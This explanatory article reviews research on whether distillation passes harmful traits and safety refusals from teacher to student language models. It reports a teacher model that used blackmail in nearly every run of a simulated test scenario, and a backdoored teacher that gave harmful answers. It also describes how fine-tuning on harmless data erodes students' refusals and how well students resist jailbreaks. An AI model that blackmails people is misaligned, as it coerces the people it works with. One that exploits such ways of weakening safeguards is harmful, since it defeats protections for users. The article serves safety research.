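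The forum post *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes a harmful tendency that did not pass to the student. The teacher, Gemma-4 31B, used blackmail in essentially every run of one version of a simulated scenario created by the AI company Anthropic. After Qwen3.5 9B trained on Gemma's responses, it used blackmail in 0 to 1% of the 90 runs per condition. One case in 90 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, which is still far below the teacher's.

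The same post describes Qwen becoming more depressive after learning from Gemma, so some unplanted traits did pass on. The difference might be that a gloomy tone could appear in many ordinary responses, while blackmail needs an unusual situation. But the student was also much smaller and started as a base model, one without chat training, which may also have changed how it approached the scenario.

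### What happens to refusals?

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) comes close to testing whether students inherit safeguards when distilled on ordinary tasks. Its students were chat models that already refused harmful requests. In several model families, distillation on harmless tasks made the students better at those tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, the standard wording placed around each request during training, made this loss of safety worse.

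All of these students were trained with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. According to the paper, training the whole model would probably cause similar damage, though perhaps to a different degree. Angell said in his talk that when his group trained the whole model on harmless answers and left out the refusals, distillation completely broke the student's safety training.

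The main cause may be fine-tuning in general rather than distillation, because Angell also noted that fine-tuning of any kind tends to weaken safeguards. A student trained on thousands of answers and no refusals may become more compliant regardless of who wrote the answers. Consistent with this, harmful responses in De Muri and colleagues' clean-teacher baseline rose from about 10% to about 20% when the training data changed to mathematics, which offers very few occasions to refuse.

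Their first experiment suggests that a student's starting point can matter more than its teacher's safeguards, so a student that starts with strong safeguards may not inherit a teacher's weak ones. Before distillation, the student model, Llama-2 Chat, gave harmful answers to about 1% of the requests without a trigger. The teacher with the RLHF-p backdoor did so 12.7% of the time, but its student did so only 1.3% of the time. The other five students ended between 2.0% and 4.3%, although their teachers gave harmful answers less often than the RLHF-p teacher.

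The role-playing jailbreak that Qwen learned to resist is the best example of a safeguard passing from a more resistant teacher to a less resistant student. Angell presented it as a qualitative example and showed the effect only for that jailbreak. Qwen's training also included refusals of harmful requests, which might have produced the improvement without Llama's answers. To rule this out, the researchers would need to train another copy of Qwen on the same refusals and its own harmless answers.

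### Teaching refusals directly

Training a student on its teacher's refusals doesn't always make it safer. AI-Radar's *Knowledge Distillation and Multilingual LLM Safety* summarises an experiment with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher and three smaller models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families as students. The students trained on o1-mini's refusals of about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in several languages. On a separate multilingual test, jailbreaks succeeded more often against all three students after this training, by as much as 16.6 percentage points.

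*SafeSteer* (2026) did better with a more targeted method. It uses a teacher steered so strongly towards refusal that it rejects nearly every request, including harmless ones. The paper reports that the students took on the teacher's safety features without its excessive refusals. For all four starting models, neither the original model nor its student refused too often on 805 harmless instructions. A student can therefore learn part of a teacher's refusal behaviour without learning all of it, but because this method specifically targets safety, the result doesn't show what ordinary distillation would pass on.

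### What a clean test would require

None of these studies cleanly tests whether a well-safeguarded teacher passes on its resistance to jailbreaks when the student trains only on ordinary tasks. Such a test would train three copies of one chat model: one on the safeguarded teacher's answers, one on answers from the same teacher without its safety training, and one on the chat model's own answers. Researchers would remove every refusal and safety-related request from all three training sets, then try the same jailbreaks on the three copies and the original model.

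If the first copy resisted more jailbreaks than the second, the teacher's safeguards would be the likely reason. If all three became equally easy to jailbreak, fine-tuning itself would be the cause. Interpreting safety tests of distilled reasoning models also requires the original model's score, because a poor result may reflect safeguards that were already weak before distillation.

The test should also count refusals separately from the quality of harmful answers. A judge that scores both together can make a student look less safe because distillation has made it more capable. It can also make a student look safer than it is, because a student that no longer refuses may have lost some of its ability and fail to give a useful harmful answer.
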